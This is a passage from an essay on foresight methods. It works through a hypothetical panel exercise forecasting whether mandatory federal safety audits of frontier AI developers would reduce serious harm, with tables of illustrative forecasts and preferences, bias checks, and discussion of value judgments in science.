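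Audits can also check different things. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer complies with the state's law, including the requirement to follow the developer's own published safety plan. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also make the largest developers hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Panellists who imagine the second kind of audit will probably forecast a larger effect than those who imagine the first. The organisers therefore specify one policy: from the start of 2029, a federal law requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo a level 2 audit each year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

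They must also describe what happens if Congress does not pass this law, because some audits will take place anyway. Illinois will require them from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties. The panel in this example is therefore comparing two futures. In one, a federal law replaces the Illinois law. In the other, Illinois keeps its law and other audits remain voluntary. The effect of the federal law may well be smaller than it would be in a comparison with no audits at all.

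### Interests first, then private forecasts

Panellists declare their interests before they forecast. The Illinois law forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it requires audit reports to list any conflicts of interest among the people involved. A foresight panel can copy the disclosure requirement, but copying the ban would exclude some of the people who know most.

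The organisers have to ask, because they can't infer someone's position from their industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, even though it would have to undergo federal audits. OpenAI also supported two California laws on AI auditors that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Audit firms gain customers when audits are required. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a "giant loophole" in the White House's deal with the companies, and a note above the article discloses that Desai's firm sells the kind of service the article discusses. The criticism may be correct, but readers need that disclosure to judge it.

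Ten forecasters then privately estimate the chance of serious harm without the law and with it. The organisers tell them to assume that one senator decided the vote for reasons unrelated to AI. Otherwise, they might reason that Congress would pass the law only after a frightening accident, which would make the law look dangerous. The forecasters then read one another's reasons, with names removed, and answer again. One of them might argue, as Brundage and colleagues do, that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often.

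After the second forecast, the organisers ask each forecaster how many percentage points audits would have to take off the chance of serious harm to be worth their costs. The answers show the forecasters' own preferences, and the organisers use them only to check the forecasts for bias.

| Forecaster | Chance of harm without the law | With the law | Reduction (points) | Reduction that would justify the costs (points) |
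|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 34% | 16 | 2 |
| B | 20% | 16% | 4 | 3 |
| C | 40% | 28% | 12 | 5 |
| D | 30% | 22% | 8 | 6 |
| E | 35% | 25% | 10 | 4 |
| F | 35% | 25% | 10 | 10 |
| G | 15% | 12% | 3 | 12 |
| H | 30% | 22% | 8 | 9 |
| I | 10% | 8% | 2 | 15 |
| J | 35% | 28% | 7 | 14 |
| **Average** | **30%** | **22%** | **8** | **8** |

### Will Congress pass the law?

A third, smaller group of people who know Congress well forecasts whether the law will be in force by 2029. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, 23 July 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its two-year term ends in January 2027 lapse, and somebody has to introduce them again. Suppose this group puts the chance at 40 per cent. The overall chance of serious harm is then:

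0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 30 = 26.8%

An insurer setting prices for 2030 would want this figure, but members of Congress, like the Commission in the citizen panel example, need the two conditional forecasts.

### What are the outcomes worth?

A separate panel of 100 people, including randomly selected citizens and people who use or build AI products, now judges the outcomes. The panel needs to know how much audits would cost and how long they would delay releases, which also have to be forecast. If panellists made these forecasts themselves, someone who expected audits to delay new medical tools by six months would object more than someone who expected three weeks, even if both disliked delay equally. The forecasters therefore tell every panellist that audits will cost each developer $30 million a year and delay each major release by three weeks.

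The panellists count one serious harm as 100 and rate these costs on the same scale. Each percentage point off the chance of harm is then worth 1, and the value of the law is:

(30% − 22%) × 100 − costs = 8 − costs

Suppose the panel splits into two groups.

| | 60 panellists | 40 panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the law | 30 | 30 |
| Expected harm with the law | 22 | 22 |
| Benefit of the law | 8 | 8 |
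| Costs | 5 | 12 |
| **Net value** | **+3** | **−4** |

The two groups accept the same forecast and reach opposite conclusions, and neither has made a mistake. They would agree under a different forecast, since both would support the law if audits reduced the chance of harm by more than 12 points, and neither would if the reduction were less than 5 points.

Changing the policy could also help. Suppose lighter audits at level 1 would reduce the chance by only 6 points, but the groups put the cost of these audits at 3 and 5. Both groups would then support the law, by margins of 3 and 1. People who argue only about the original proposal could easily miss this option, as with the police bullets in Denver.

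The calculation gives a cut from 30 to 22 per cent the same value as a cut from 8 per cent to zero, but some people would value removing a risk completely much more. The organisers should ask about this before doing the multiplication.

### What a single score would hide

If the organisers had instead asked the 100 panellists how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "mandatory audits are the future of AI safety", the 60 supporters might have answered 4 and the 40 opponents 2, for an average of 3.2. A summary would probably describe the panel as mildly positive, even though no panellist held that view.

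A panel that disagreed about something else could produce the same score. In the second panel below, everyone puts the costs at 5, but they disagree about whether audits work.

| | First panel: supporters | First panel: opponents | Second panel: supporters | Second panel: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Expected reduction in harm | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Costs | 5 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
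| Net value | +3 | −4 | +3 | −4 |
| Agreement score | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Congress should respond differently to these two panels. In the first panel, a trial that confirmed the 8 points would change nobody's mind, so Congress would do better to look for cheaper audits or to vote. In the second panel, better evidence could settle the dispute, so Congress might pay for trial audits.

### Do the forecasts follow the preferences?

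The last column of the forecasters' table can be used to check for bias. On average, the five forecasters (A to E) who would accept audits for the smallest reductions expect the law to cut the chance of harm from 35 to 25 per cent. The other five expect a cut from 25 to 19 per cent. Across all ten, the correlation between expected and required reductions is −0.62.

Asking the forecasters whether they support the law would have been much less useful. People who think audits work well have a good reason to support them, so the two answers would go together even without any bias. But how much someone minds expense and delay should make no difference to how well audits work. Even so, the correlation doesn't prove bias, because a forecaster who has dealt with incompetent auditors may reasonably consider audits both costly and useless. The pattern might also be chance, since with only ten people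 the plausible range for the correlation runs from −0.90 to 0.01.

Finding out whether a bias would matter is more useful. If Congress believed only forecasters A to E, who expect a 10-point reduction, the first group of panellists would support the law by 5 and the second would oppose it by 2. If Congress believed only F to J, who expect a 6-point reduction, the first group would support the law by 1 and the second would oppose it by 6. Neither group changes sides, so in this example the panellists' disagreement doesn't depend on which forecasters are right.

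The check also shows that the forecasters should next discuss how dangerous AI will be without the law, because most of the gap comes from their different views on this. A to E expect audits to remove 29 per cent of the risk and F to J expect 24 per cent, so the two groups nearly agree about how well audits work.

### What to publish

The organisers can fit the results into one table. Many published exercises leave out half of its entries, but a reader who has them all can redo the calculation with different values.

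| Entry | In the audit example |
|---|---|
| Outcome, dates and who settles disputes | At least one incident under the Illinois definition, 2029–2032; three named judges |
| Policy and alternative | Federal level 2 audits; otherwise the Illinois law and voluntary audits |
| Forecasts, with the middle half of the answers | 30% without the law (20–35%); 22% with it (16–28%) |
| Effect of the law | 8 points (4–10) |
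| Chance that the law is in force by 2029 | 40% |
| Preferences by group | 60 people put the costs at 5 and support the law by 3; 40 put them at 12 and oppose it by 4 |
| Correlation between forecasters' preferences and the effect they expect | −0.62 (plausible range −0.90 to 0.01) |
| Interests | A works for an audit firm and I for an AI developer; without them, the effect is 7.8 points |
| Sponsor | Who paid, how much, and whether they chose questions or panellists or saw drafts |
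| Recommendation | In a separate document, with the names of those who make it |

Even with the table, nobody will ever be able to score the forecast for the option Congress rejects, and a forecaster with a stake in the result can still slant an answer, as described earlier. Three further objections concern whether organisers can or should separate forecasts from preferences at all.

### Choosing the question is a value judgment

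The result depends on how the organisers define catastrophic harm. Levi and colleagues note that New York's law counts an incident as catastrophic only above 100 people, twice the number in Illinois. Under that definition, the forecasters might expect the law to reduce the chance of harm from 20 to 16 per cent. That benefit of 4 percentage points would no longer cover the costs, which the larger group puts at 5, so the group would turn against the law even though its members had not changed their minds about audits. They should also lower that figure, because they are now comparing the costs with a worse kind of harm, but they may well forget to.

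Both definitions leave out harm that accumulates over many smaller incidents. They would not count a chatbot that encourages hundreds of people, one at a time, to hurt themselves, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine that risk too. And if an exercise asks only about audits, Congress can't learn from it whether making companies publish more would achieve most of the benefit for less money. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

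Technical terms can also contain value judgments. In the FRONTIER Act, safeguards reach an "acceptable" level when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who certifies that a company meets this standard has weighed medical advances and profits against possible deaths. If the organisers asked forecasters whether audits would make risks acceptable, the answers would also mix predictions with value judgments. The organisers could avoid this by asking for the probability of a catastrophe if audits were required.

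For the other choices, the best the organisers can do is let the second panel pick the outcomes and thresholds before the forecasters start, and publish forecasts for more than one threshold. The panel has a better claim to make these decisions than the organisers do, and the extra forecasts let readers see how much the choice of threshold matters. The panel's choices are still value judgments, and someone has to choose the panel.

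### How much evidence is enough?

The earlier objection, that how much evidence experts need depends on how bad a mistake would be, goes back to Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). On this view, we should be more certain that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work.

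Jeffrey (1956) replied, as MacGillivray did much later, that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. The audit exercise follows this advice and doesn't require any forecaster to declare AI safe or unsafe. A cautious panellist and a bold one can both use the same estimate of 22 per cent.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 22 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 22 per cent is the right figure, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. This argument is less convincing, because forecasters can report how confident they are without first ruling out every other number, just as people can say they feel cold without first proving it.

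A later version of the argument is harder to answer. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that values also play a role before scientists reach a conclusion, for instance when they decide how to classify unclear data. In a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, Douglas wants scientists to consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

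Suppose a forecaster bases the estimate on ten past incidents. An AI model clearly contributed to the damage in six of them, and its role in the other four is doubtful. Counting all ten gives an estimated 30 per cent chance of serious harm without the law, but counting only the six clear ones gives 18 per cent. If audits remove the same share of the risk in both cases, the benefit falls from 8 to 4.8, and the larger group of panellists goes from supporting the law by 3 to opposing it by 0.2. The verdict therefore depends on whether the forecaster counts the four doubtful incidents, and a forecaster who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm will tend to count them.

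Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid such decisions by stating their uncertainties openly and wording their findings carefully, as the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Under this approach, the forecaster would report both 18 and 30 per cent and explain the difference. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, objects that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and that the original criticism applies to its work too.

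Reporting two figures is better than choosing one without saying so, because the second panel can then decide which mistake it fears more. But a forecaster makes dozens of such choices and can't report every combination. Twenty yes-or-no choices would produce more than a million combinations. A forecast of "between 0 and 100 per cent" would avoid these choices but would be useless to Congress. The exercise therefore answers Rudner's original argument well enough for practical purposes. It can answer Douglas's version only partly, by exposing the few choices that change the result most.

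### Mixing on purpose

Many futures researchers would object that the exercise misses the point of foresight. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, write that looking ahead can mean being prepared for the future rather than predicting it. They quote the foresight scholar Riel Miller, who thinks the challenge is to find ways to "live and act with not-knowing the future". In their view, stories about the future work by placing the audience inside them, and have little effect without that engagement. A table of probabilities is unlikely to engage people in this way.

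Some workshops mix hopes and expectations to motivate people. *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop held by SCRIPTS, a research group in Berlin, in which small groups imagined life with AI over the next ten years. Hermann, who had been sceptical of utopias, guided the group that had to write a positive scenario. Its members listed the uses of AI they wanted, such as fairer healthcare, and then described a day in the life of a teenager called Kai. One participant said he had never thought so positively about the future, and that people can achieve anything they can imagine.

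The participant's new hope may be valuable. But his last remark is a forecast, and a poor one, because people can imagine many things that never happen. Hermann's account also doesn't show whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

This objection doesn't count against separation when nobody will use the result as a forecast. A group that wants to inspire its members doesn't need to estimate the chance that Kai's world will come about, as long as the published text is labelled as a hope. Once a ministry cites the story as what "participants foresee", the ministry's readers need the probability, and the audit exercise is designed to provide it. The exercise would be a bad way to generate new ideas, because it fixes the policy and the outcome before the panel starts. Organisers who want new ideas should hold an open scenario workshop first and choose their forecasting questions from what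 it produces.

### Time and commitment

The exercise needs three groups of people, two rounds of forecasts and a day or so for the second panel. Longer exercises lose participants. The German study of farming and food lost more than half of its experts over three rounds. A town council with one free evening can still do a small version in which everyone writes down two probabilities and one preference before the discussion starts, and somebody lists the interests of those present.

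Commitment is a more serious worry. Persson, Amann and colleagues argue in *Co-Creating the Future with AI* that decision-makers who feel no ownership of a scenario are unlikely to act on it. They tested a way to create a sense of ownership among ten managers of a Swedish municipal energy and environment company. Two groups each chose a set of recycling trends, and the organisers had ChatGPT turn each set into a scenario. The six managers who answered a survey tended to agree that creating a scenario gave them a sense of ownership.

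Ownership could also make people overrate the future they wrote, so Persson and colleagues asked managers which of four scenarios best captured the possible future. Three of the six who answered chose the one they had helped to create. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that participation doesn't bias people. But each manager had helped to create only one of the four, so someone choosing at random would have picked it a quarter of the time. The observed rate was twice that, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance, so the survey can't show whether there was a bias.

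In the audit exercise, the second panel would probably feel some ownership, because its members choose the outcomes and decide what they are worth. The forecasters have less reason to care how their forecasts are used, which helps accuracy but gives the advice fewer advocates in Congress. If organisers want the same people to forecast and to become committed, they should collect the forecasts first, before anyone has a scenario to defend. A low forecast might discourage the group before it starts, so organisers could keep the forecasts sealed until the group has written its plan, and then ask what would have to change to make the plan more likely.
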